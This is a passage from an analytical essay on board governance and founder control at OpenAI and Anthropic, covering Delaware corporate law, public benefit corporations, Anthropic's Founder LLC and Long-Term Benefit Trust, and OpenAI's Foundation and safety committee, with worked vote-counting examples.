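# Founder influence and board governance at AI organisations with safety reputations

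## Boards, founders and companies bound to a mission

Some organisations that build advanced artificial intelligence ask for public trust because they have a stated purpose beyond profit and leaders with a reputation for taking the technology's dangers seriously. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each has raised billions of dollars from investors who want a return, and each gives people whom those investors did not appoint a say in how much profit to give up for the mission. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, see this as a conflict built into both companies.

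Founders make the conflict harder to settle. A founder's character may be the main reason staff, customers and governments trust the organisation, but the founder may also be the one person someone must be able to overrule. People disagree about who should hold that power and whether it would work when needed.

### What a board does

A board of directors is a small group with final authority over an organisation. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law applies to their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the corporation's business or directs those who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. In practice, directors meet occasionally, approve long-term plans and oversee the performance of a chief executive, who handles the daily work. State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*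 includes hiring and firing executives among a board's ordinary business decisions. Some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent.

A board normally acts by a majority of the directors present at a meeting. It can also act without meeting if every director consents. A founder on the board can therefore withhold consent, and the other directors can then act only by holding a meeting and winning the vote.

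Courts seldom interfere with board decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision that a board made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, so long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive after a proper process therefore faces little risk in court.

### Whom directors serve, and who picks them

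In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove them with or without cause. But if the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, only the holders of that class can vote to remove those directors without cause, unless the charter provides another way. A single special share can therefore give its holder the power to elect and remove most of a board, even if little money was invested in it.

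Young technology companies usually hand much of this power to investors. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in risky startups, insist on board seats as a condition of investing and together often hold most of the votes (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. They may look after workers or the wider public only as far as this also serves the stockholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's note on a recent ruling, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026).

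The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in its *Guide for Board Members of Charitable Organizations* (2022), advises directors of the state's charities that they owe their duties to the charitable mission at least as much as to the organisation, and sometimes more. This implies that a board might be right to let the organisation shrink or even fail if keeping it alive would damage the mission. The directors of an ordinary company, unlike those of a nonprofit, have shareholders and could not easily defend that choice. The guide also says that directors can dismiss the chief executive as well as hire one.

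Some nonprofits have members who elect the board. The *NonProf Directors Handbook 2022* (2022) explains that where there are no members, the board is often self-perpetuating, meaning that the directors choose their own replacements. OpenAI's original nonprofit worked this way because its directors were its only members. This arrangement stops investors from choosing the board, but it also means that if the board goes wrong, nobody else inside the organisation can remove it.

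A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so, as Fried and Reiter point out, directors could treat the three equally, or give profit a fifth of the weight and split the rest between the other two.

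The balancing duty is also hard to enforce. Directors meet it if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance (in a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less). The people the public benefit is meant to help have no claim. For more than a decade, no Delaware court ruled on what these duties mean. The first decision came on July 29, 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). Investors in a private PBC had agreed to a financing that would raise their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated it. The court dismissed the claims. It held that directors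 selling control of a PBC cannot aim only at the best price, although directors of an ordinary company must, and it applied the statute's lenient test to the conduct of the directors who had been sued.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status gives directors wide freedom to put a mission ahead of profit, but it gives almost nobody the power to make them do so. It also does not change who elects the directors, so if ordinary investors choose the board, they can choose people who will favour investors when balancing profit against the mission.

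### Keeping control apart from money

A founder or donor who worries about this can use supervoting shares, among other methods, to stop control from following ownership. These shares carry far more votes than their portion of the company's value would give them. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, the founders of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, kept control through two classes of shares after they sold stock to the public in 1984.

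Another way to bind a company to a mission is a purpose trust, in which trustees hold shares for a stated purpose. The Milton Hershey School Trust, for instance, holds roughly 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey and spends its income on a school.

Self-perpetuating boards can exist inside for-profit companies too. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of eleven on which nine independent directors would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. Such directors are mission guardians, people outside the investors' control who can put a stated purpose above profit. How much they conflict with investors depends on the purpose. Fried and Reiter note that Hershey's trustees need the company to make money because that money funds the school, so they and the other investors mostly want the same thing. By contrast, a guardian whose purpose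 is that AI should benefit humanity may have to stop a profitable product.

### Formal and informal influence

All of this concerns formal influence, meaning votes, board seats and rights of appointment. Founders also have informal influence through staff loyalty, friendships with funders, knowledge that nobody else has and a public profile. This influence isn't written into any charter, but it can be stronger than the formal kind.

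In a hypothetical nonprofit research lab with five directors and a hundred staff, the founder is chief executive but has no board seat or veto. Four directors come to believe that the founder has been hiding bad safety results from them. They have the legal right to dismiss the founder immediately.

But eighty of the staff joined because of the founder, and a rival lab has offered jobs to anyone who leaves. The two funders who provide nearly all the lab's money have hinted that their next grants depend on who is in charge. Suppose the directors score each outcome by how well it would serve the mission. Keeping the founder scores 60. Appointing a new chief executive scores 80 if the lab keeps its staff and funding, and 20 if it loses them. If *p* is the chance of losing them, dismissal is worth 80 − 60*p* on average, which beats 60 only when *p* is below one third. The directors think *p*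 is about 0.8, which makes dismissal worth 32. They therefore keep the founder, or they go ahead with the dismissal and ask the founder to come back when staff start resigning.

The founder has this power without casting a vote, and perhaps without making a threat. It weakens if the staff have nowhere good to go, if the funders have committed their money for years ahead, or if the board has a successor ready whom the staff respect. It also weakens as the founder's conduct gets worse. If the directors had scored keeping the founder at 10, dismissal would have been right even if the staff were certain to leave, though the directors would have needed the courage to accept a wrecked lab as the better result. OpenAI's board faced a similar problem in November 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave after it dismissed Sam Altman, the co-founder and chief executive.

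Founders also have informal influence inside the boardroom. They often pick the first directors, and Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Strong Boards* compares such a board to a line of ducklings that follows the founder for decades, with the founder choosing each new one. Cathy Barr, who wrote a guide to the subject with Susanna Kislenko, told Carleton University that founders sometimes try to keep directors from learning what a board should do.

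### Founder's syndrome

People who work with nonprofits use the term "founder's syndrome" for the harm that follows when an organisation cannot act independently of its founder. Popik's *Founder's Syndrome* lists article titles from 1997 and 1998 that use the phrase. Later writers turn to Block and Rosenberg's study *Toward an Understanding of Founder's Syndrome* (2002), which treats the syndrome as a matter of power and privilege. In the study, self-interest means using one's privileged position to get a result that others in the organisation may not want.

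Block and Rosenberg surveyed Colorado nonprofits about their governance and compared founder-led organisations with the rest. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Rediagnosing Founder's Syndrome* (2013) reports that board members had term limits in 31% of the founder-led organisations and 49% of the others, and that boards met at least quarterly in 80% and 87% respectively. Respondents in founder-led organisations were more likely to name the executive director as the most influential person at a board meeting. But founder-led organisations were also more likely to have reviewed their mission in the past year, to get full participation at board meetings and to send out the agenda beforehand.

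Block and Rosenberg concluded that some of the stories about founders were considerably true. The *Nonprofit Quarterly* article, whose author had found no other empirical study of the question, calls the results inconclusive. That seems the fairer reading, because the founder-led organisations also had smaller budgets, and a small charity may lack term limits because of its size. More importantly, the survey covered how boards behave and who seems to lead them, but not whether founders damaged the work.

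The article's other criticism is directly relevant to AI companies. Writers on nonprofits tend to treat the founder as the danger to the mission, while legal scholars who study businesses with a social purpose tend to assume that the founder will protect it, and they worry about the owners who come next. Both concerns apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which each have a mission, investors and founders who still have a great deal of influence.

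### OpenAI and Anthropic

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations were too small for its plans. In 2019, the board moved the operating business into a new for-profit arm so that it could take a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Investors could earn up to a set multiple of their investment, and any excess would go to the nonprofit, whose directors kept full control. Each investor received a written warning that it would be wise to see the investment "in the spirit of a donation". In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation without a profit cap, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors.

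A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They included the siblings Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy, according to Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies. OpenAI had mission guardians because it started as a nonprofit, while Anthropic chose to have them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and gain the right over time to elect a majority of the board. The co-founders also hold voting power through a joint entity, the Founder LLC.

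### Who should hold the power

There are four main views on who should have final control of a company bound to a mission. The first is that the founders should keep it, because they care most about the mission and anyone who replaced them would be more likely to trade it away. The second is that no founder deserves that much trust, so an independent board with no financial stake must be able to dismiss them. Fried and Reiter take the investors' side, arguing that guardians who answer to nobody can ruin both the company and the mission, so a large majority of stockholders needs some way to remove them. The fourth view is that insiders can get around, outlast or rewrite any arrangement they made themselves, so only outside enforcement by courts, regulators or state attorneys general is reliable.

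## The view that founders should keep control

Supporters of founder control doubt that anyone else will reliably protect the company's mission. Investors want a return. Outside directors may be able and honest, but they learn most of what they know about a company from its executives. The founders chose the mission, and supporters argue that if they also hold the votes, nobody can buy or pressure the company into dropping it.

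Anthropic made this argument about itself in the prospectus for its initial public offering, which described its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Reuters reported the phrase from an early copy, in a story that The Straits Times published as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The co-founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah.

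Part of the founders' claim to control rests on their technical knowledge. According to Financial Express, Kaplan is chief science officer, McCandlish is chief architect, Brown is in charge of computing power, and Olah leads research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL. A supporter of founder control would expect the founders to be the first to notice that a model was unsafe. They probably would be, but they would also have the most invested in releasing it.

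The founders have also staked a good deal on the mission. They left OpenAI in 2020, have stayed together since, and have pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. Each kept roughly 240 million shares and share options after the sale, worth about $20 billion at the offer price (ignoring the cost of exercising the options), so the pledge would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the suspicion of greed, but a founder who plans to give away $16 billion still has a reason to want the shares to be worth more.

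The main argument for founder control is that founders with enough votes can refuse investors. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives the usual defence of such shares, that they let leaders plan for the long term without chasing each quarter's share price. Anthropic says it has passed up revenue by limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and by choosing to use its computing power for research and safety instead of building image and video generators. On the day trading began, Dario Amodei promised that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

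Anthropic made both of those choices before its founders had a majority of the votes, so the examples don't show that the founders needed one. A defender of founder control can reply that the company was private then, and that few stock-exchange investors buy shares for the sake of the mission.

Founder votes also protect a company from unwanted buyers. Anthropic acknowledges that its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. At most companies this is a disadvantage for shareholders, who may miss a good price. But Anthropic has long warned about advanced AI falling into authoritarian hands, and for a company with that fear, being hard to buy is one purpose of founder control.

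### How Founder LLC works

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company raised $81.3 billion from the sale, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

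Founder control was a late addition to Anthropic's plan for a listed company. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the company's prospectus and finds no founder share in the first. In that draft, control sat with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as guardian of the mission. The founders' share and their majority came later.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which contains the prospectus, outlines the arrangement. A limited liability company, Founder LLC, holds a single Class F share, and the LLC's only initial members are the seven co-founders. (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that they do not include Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder.) The Class F share gives no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on matters the company puts to its stockholders generally.

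Founder LLC's voting power is fixed at 50.1%. If Anthropic issued a billion more ordinary (Class A) shares, Class A holders would divide the same 49.9% of the votes among more shares. The founders' ordinary holdings could shrink without reducing the Class F share's votes, as long as each founder kept the minimum needed to stay in the LLC.

Inside the LLC, each continuing founder has one vote, and a majority decides how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven are enough. If the founders cannot agree, the LLC must cast its votes in the same proportions as the other stockholders, who therefore decide the outcome. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split evenly over a merger. If 60% of the other stockholders' votes favour the merger, the LLC casts 60% of its votes for it and 40% against, and the merger passes.

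A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for "cause", which usually means misconduct. Reuters' list does not include dismissal without cause, so a founder whom the board dismissed over strategy would apparently keep a vote in the LLC and, through it, a say over the Class F share.

The arrangement has no end date. It begins to wind down when two or fewer of the co-founders or their successors remain, and a transition period follows. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, with one group up for election each year. On a board of seven, the largest group would have three seats, so a hostile investor who won every seat on offer in one year would still lack a majority. If the Trust still had its own special share, it would continue to choose most of the directors,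 so the staggered terms matter most if both special shares are gone.

### What the votes add up to

After the sale, each founder holds about 3.2% of Class A. Class A has 49.9% of all votes, so each founder's shares carry about 1.6% of the total. The founders control these shares individually, outside the LLC.

| Holder | Share of Class A | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| One founder's own shares | 3.2% | 1.6% |
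| Four founders' own shares | 12.8% | 6.4% |
| Seven founders' own shares | 22.4% | 11.2% |
| Founder LLC's Class F share | none | 50.1% |
| Seven founders and the LLC together | 22.4% | 61.3% |
| All other Class A holders | 77.6% | 38.7% |

The Class F share gives seven united founders 61.3% of the votes. Without it, they would have had 22.4%, a strong position but one that a few large funds could overcome. If Anthropic held back a profitable model and every outside investor voted to replace the directors whom the founders help to elect, the founders would still win comfortably.

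Four founders would win even if the other three sided with the public. The four would have 56.5% of the votes, from the Class F share and their own 6.4%, against 43.5% for everybody else. The four, who together own about 13% of the ordinary shares, can therefore decide anything that needs only a simple majority of the general vote.

### What the votes cannot do

The Trust elects and removes four of the seven directors, and the founders have the decisive vote on the other three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that, before the listing, common stockholders chose two directors (both Amodeis) and investors with preferred shares chose a third, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The new structure gave the founders the decisive vote on the investors' seat, but not a board majority.

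The main difference between Anthropic and a company like Meta is that Dario Amodei cannot replace the four directors chosen by the Trust, whereas Mark Zuckerberg's supervoting shares let him replace any director who turns against him. Four of the board's seven votes are normally enough to dismiss a chief executive. The Trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it would have to rely on the directors it had chosen.

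Under Delaware law, the board and then the stockholders must normally approve mergers and changes to the charter. The founders and the Trust's directors can each block such a step, but neither group can complete one alone. Formally, the Class F share is therefore mostly a veto, and the founders' day-to-day power comes from their jobs.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who publishes as thezvi, expects the founders to run Anthropic largely as they wish for as long as the Class F share lasts. He notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters, and their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the Trust's power over the board is a firm check on the founders only while many employees would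 side with the Trust in a dispute, which they may not do if the founders are well liked.

### The entrenchment objection

Large investors have objected to founder control for years. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds and other big shareholders, holds that each share of common stock should have one vote. In 2025, CII's *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock* extended this policy to any device that separates votes from ownership in a similar way. A Class F share with 50.1% of the votes and no economic value separates them almost completely.

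Manifest's *CII calls for legislation to enhance transparency of multi-class voting* (2025) summarises a letter in which the CII told a congressional committee that a "founder-knows-best" approach becomes riskier for investors over time. The CII argued that managers settle in and overlook the need for change, and that insiders can act as they like, in ways that harm the company's culture and the wider community, with little risk of losing their jobs.

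The point about job security applies less to Anthropic than to most companies with supervoting shares, because the founders do not choose most of the board. The point about time applies fully, because the people who understood the company best in 2021 may not understand it best in 2036, and they may have changed their minds about the mission or fallen out. A fixed end date would deal with this by forcing the founders to win their votes back on merit. Founder LLC instead ends when too few members remain, so it could last for decades if at least three stay healthy, employed and invested.

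Anthropic's defenders can object to an end date on founder control for a reason that founders of an ordinary software company don't have. Mowshowitz remarks that the Class F share should outlast the point at which Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If the most dangerous decisions fall within the next several years, a ten-year limit would not affect them, and a three-year limit might remove the founders' votes just when they were most needed. Someone who expects slower progress should find the lack of a limit much more troubling.

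The stronger reply to the CII is that Anthropic has divided control among seven people with equal votes. No single founder has the power that Elon Musk has at SpaceX, where the recent share sale concentrated control in him. If Dario Amodei wanted to sell the company or abandon a safety commitment, he would need three of the other six to agree before he could use the Class F share. They would have little financial reason to defer to him, since the seven own nearly equal stakes.

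How much this restrains anyone depends on whether the founders would ever vote against each other. Reuters describes them as a close-knit group that has stayed united since it left OpenAI, and two of them are brother and sister. Their unity supports the claim that they are reliable stewards, but seven friends who agree about nearly everything may act much like one person, which would make them a weaker check on one another.

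The check also weakens as members leave. A founder needs three allies when there are seven members, two when there are five, and one when there are three, while the Class F share keeps its full 50.1%. If the last three members included both Amodeis, the two of them could direct the share without anyone else's agreement.

Another defence is that investors consented, since Anthropic disclosed the arrangement on the front page of its prospectus and anyone who disliked it could buy something else. The lawyer writing for The Legal 500 contrasts this with the web security company Cloudflare, whose founders tried to add to their control seven years after going public and ended up in court, and advises founders to settle control before they sell the first public share. The defence is fair for investors who read prospectuses but weaker for people who save through index funds. Anthropic could qualify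 for the Nasdaq-100 index after only 15 days of trading, and the funds that track it would then have to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of the Class F share. Investors' consent also does not cover the people outside the company whom its models might harm, and whom its mission is supposed to protect.

### What success under founders can show

Supporters of founder control often cite companies that grew enormous under their founders. Comparing many founder-led companies with many led by hired executives would be a fairer test, but even that can mislead because founders do not keep their posts at random.

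Founders may well matter, but a raw comparison between companies run by founders and companies run by replacements will exaggerate how much, because boards replace founders more often when companies do badly. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies where founders make no difference, fifty do well and fifty do badly. Boards replace the founder at ten of the successful companies and forty of the failing ones. Of the fifty companies still run by founders, forty are successful, compared with ten of the fifty run by replacements. Keeping the founder seems to raise the chance of success from 20% to 80%, even though it had no effect.

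Voting control has the same problem. Founders can usually demand supervoting shares only when investors are desperate to invest, so the companies they control were often already doing unusually well. Anthropic had disclosed the Class F share when it sold its shares above the range it first set, and they rose by more than a third on the first day. Investors evidently did not mind founder control enough to stay away, but nobody can tell from the price whether they would have paid more without it.

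Even if a careful study avoided these problems and showed that founder control raises the value of shares, it would be little evidence about safety. A share price is an estimate of what a company will earn for its owners, and it reflects harm to other people only to the extent that the company is likely to pay for it. By that measure, a founder who releases a lucrative but dangerous model and gets lucky does better than one who cancels it. Anthropic warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and reduce the value of their shares. On the founders' own argument, the structure is meant to produce some of those decisions.

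Meta's history shows that founder control does not always promote safety. Shareholder activists spent years trying to raise children's safety at the company's annual meetings and pressing for more caution. The company resisted, and Zuckerberg's votes ensured that the activists could not win. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject. Supervoting shares protect whatever the founder wants, so the argument for them at Anthropic depends on what its seven founders want and will continue to want.

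The early signs on that are mixed. On the day trading began, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of new systems for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe. But Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a business plan centred on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, together with a claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. He concluded that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own, but would slow down in other ways only if the whole industry did. A founder could sincerely believe in caution and also believe that falling behind less careful rivals would be worse. In that case, the pressure to hurry would come from the founders' own view of the race, and freedom from investors would not relieve it.

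The founders' votes also do not free Anthropic from its financial commitments. By the end of September 2026, The Tech Portal reports, the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, before the proceeds of its share sale. It could afford a short pause, but a long one would cut the revenue it is counting on to pay the rest. About $111 billion of the commitments are to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, and Anthropic must pay most of its cloud bills whether or not it uses the computers. Google and Amazon are also major shareholders. Their Class N shares carry no ordinary votes, but the founders cannot use their own votes to cancel what Anthropic owes the two companies as suppliers.

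## The view that an independent board must be able to dismiss the founder

Large bills can change how a careful person judges risk. A founder might hold back a worrying model one year and, two years later, with rivals ahead and payments due, decide in good faith that a similar model is safe enough. The founder is badly placed to notice the change, having both set the old standard and relaxed it. People who want an independent board think that someone who gains nothing from a release must be able to refuse it, and to replace a founder who won't listen. They can hold this view without thinking that founders are greedy or dishonest.

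Anthropic has already loosened one of its rules in response to competition. It used to pause work on a model it could classify as dangerous. In February 2026 it said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite. This may have been sensible, since a pause at one company achieves little if another is already selling a comparable model. But the people who made the decision also stood to profit from it, and an outsider can't tell how much that influenced them.

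Independent directors need to know enough about AI to recognise a poor explanation, but they don't need to know more than the founder does. Their power to dismiss the founder can be useful even if they never use it. A chief executive who has to satisfy directors with no shares may order a week-long test that would otherwise have seemed a waste of time.

Fried and Reiter describe the standard doubt about such directors, which is that they will do too little. The company needs investors' money and its partners' help, it would struggle without its founder, and many of its employees own shares. Directors who put the mission first may have to resist all of these people at once, with nothing to gain personally. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried in different ways to protect the people who guard their missions from this pressure.

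### OpenAI's two boards

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Fried and Reiter say that holders of two-thirds of the shares held by other stockholders can remove a third of the directors within twelve months, but the Foundation would then choose the replacements.

On most matters, OpenAI's directors must weigh the company's mission against other interests, such as shareholders' returns, as directors of any public benefit corporation do. On safety and security they must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because the company needed the revenue would be breaking the charter. OpenAI agreed to this rule with the attorneys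 general of California and Delaware in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates, considers the restructuring a major loss for the public but calls this rule the most important concession the attorneys general won.

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. When the structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation had eight directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. All except Kolter were also on the company's board. In July 2026 David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY, joined both boards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has since joined only the Foundation's board. If nobody has left, the Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them make up the company's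 entire board.

The overlap limits what the Foundation's board can add. Suppose every director who sits on both boards votes the same way on each. Five of the nine votes on the company's board would be enough to dismiss Altman. If only four directors wanted to dismiss him, they would lose the company vote, but with Kolter and Christiano they would have six of the eleven votes at the Foundation, which could then replace some of the company's directors. If only three wanted to, they would lose on both boards. The Foundation's separate members could therefore change the result only if the company's directors split five to four.

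OpenAI says that it shares directors between the Foundation's board and the company's to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. Sharing directors may help, because a nonprofit board with no presence at the company might hear about important decisions too late. But directors who approve a commercial plan on the company's board must then judge it again at the Foundation, where rejecting it would mean overruling their own decision.

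### The power to stop a release

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release without dismissing anyone. It oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI and can require the company to take other measures to reduce a risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee had four members in November 2025: Kolter, the chair; Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command; and two other OpenAI directors. Christiano joined later. Kolter said that the new agreements largely confirmed the powers the committee already had.

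The committee has used these powers. In May 2026 Kolter testified, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. Kolter also said that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that the company had not pushed back. This is better evidence than a charter because it concerns what the committee did. However, OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed or for how long. Requesting a short delay to a minor model would be much easier than cancelling the product that the company was counting on for next year's revenue.

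A power to delay is also easier to use than a power to dismiss, because few employees would resign over a postponed release, whereas many might leave with a popular founder. But the committee cannot solve every problem by delaying models. If a chief executive repeatedly submitted unsafe models or withheld test results, directors would eventually have to consider dismissing the executive.

The committee's approval right covers "safety and security", but OpenAI hasn't said publicly how it interprets those words. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract. Without the contract, outsiders can't tell whether the committee could stop, for example, a risky experiment that OpenAI runs internally and never plans to release.

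### Anthropic's trustees

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose directors for the company's board but do not sit on it. The trust can have up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic selected the first trustees in 2023, and the trustees have since elected new members after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this design should make trustees independent enough to weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'.

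The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which pays no dividends and gives them the right to elect and remove certain directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the Trust could at first elect one of five directors, rising to two and then three. Each increase would come on a set date or when Anthropic had raised a set amount of money, whichever happened sooner. For the third seat, which would give the Trust a majority, the date was May 2027 and the amount was $6 billion. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 alone, so it met the funding condition before the deadline. The board later expanded to seven, with four seats for the Trust.

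Investors' influence tends to grow as they put in more money. Tying the stages to fundraising usefully made the guardians' power grow at the same time.

The trustees have changed quickly. The original five were Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson of the nonprofit Effective Ventures US; and Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Foundation board. Of these, only Shah remained by January 2026. He served with Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whom the Trust had just appointed. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined on July 9 (Anthropic, 2026). Cuéllar left in August. The astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, which left one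 seat vacant (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

At least nine people have therefore held the five seats in little more than three years. Frequent changes make it harder for the founders to win trustees over through long friendship, but they also give most trustees little time to learn about a company the founders have run since 2021. Christiano's departure removed a specialist in AI safety, and none of the four people serving after Stubbs's appointment comes from that field. The trustees may not need that expertise if their main job is to find good directors, but without it they would have to rely on other people's opinion of whether a model was dangerous.

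The Trust also has a looser duty than OpenAI's Foundation. Its purposes match the company's own, so trustees may weigh profit against the mission as they see fit. Fried and Reiter point out that trustees never have to ignore investors' interests and could always choose to put them first. Unlike the Foundation, the Trust has no committee that can block a release.

### Counting the votes against Dario Amodei

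The Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, so dismissal depends on the directors' votes. According to Fried and Reiter, as of April 2026 the Trust had elected four of the seven directors: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Jay Kreps, a software executive; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis; and Daniela Amodei. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and certain investors had elected Yasmin Razavi.

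Suppose that the other three Trust directors wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei and that the siblings both voted against it. Four votes make a majority of seven, so the three would fall one short. They would need either Liddell or Razavi. (If the siblings stayed away from the meeting, three of the five directors present would normally be enough, but the siblings would have every reason to attend.)

The charter at the time contained another possible obstacle. Some matters needed either the consent of the investors' director, apparently Razavi, or the votes of at least 61% of the serving directors. These matters were listed in an agreement between Anthropic and its investors that was not public, so it is unclear whether dismissing the chief executive was one of them. If it was, the votes of four of the seven directors (57%) would not have been enough without the consent of the investors' director.

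| Directors voting to dismiss | Share of seven | By simple majority | Under the 61% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings, Kreps and Narasimhan | 43% | Fails | Fails |
| These three and Liddell | 57% | Passes | Fails |
| These three and Razavi | 57% | Passes | Passes, because Razavi consents |
| All five | 71% | Passes | Passes |

With both Amodeis opposed, the rule would have given Razavi a veto. The Trust's majority would then have needed the agreement of a venture capitalist, the kind of person whose influence that majority was supposed to limit.

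The trustees could apparently also remove their own directors with or without cause, so they could have replaced Daniela Amodei with someone willing to vote for dismissal. That would have made four votes for dismissal, enough for a simple majority but still too few under the 61% rule. The Trust had three members at the time. If they decided such things by simple majority, two of them could have begun the process, although the Trust's agreements might restrict whom it appoints.

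loops, who read Anthropic's charter after the company amended it in September 2026, gives a different picture, in which the Trust had elected Hastings, Narasimhan and (by inference) Liddell, but not Daniela Amodei. Kreps had resigned in May and the Trust hadn't yet filled the seat. Perhaps directors had changed seats since April, or one account has the seats wrong. The 61% rule had gone from the charter, but the investors' agreement probably still gave Razavi some special powers.

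The vacancy made the Amodeis harder to outvote. Dismissal would have needed the votes of four of the six directors, so Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and Razavi would all have had to agree. A three–three tie would have kept Dario Amodei in the job, even though Anthropic's chief executive, who normally breaks ties, cannot do so when he has a personal conflict of interest.

Under the structure in Anthropic's prospectus, Founder LLC decides who holds the three seats that the Trust doesn't fill. If the Trust fills all four of its seats with people from outside the company, those directors can dismiss Dario Amodei without anyone else's support. If it leaves one vacant, its three directors again need the vote of a director from the founders' side. That vote may be harder to get than Razavi's was in April, because the founders can now decide whether that director keeps the seat. Filling the vacancy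 promptly therefore matters more than it would at an ordinary company.

### Who picked the guardians, and what they owe

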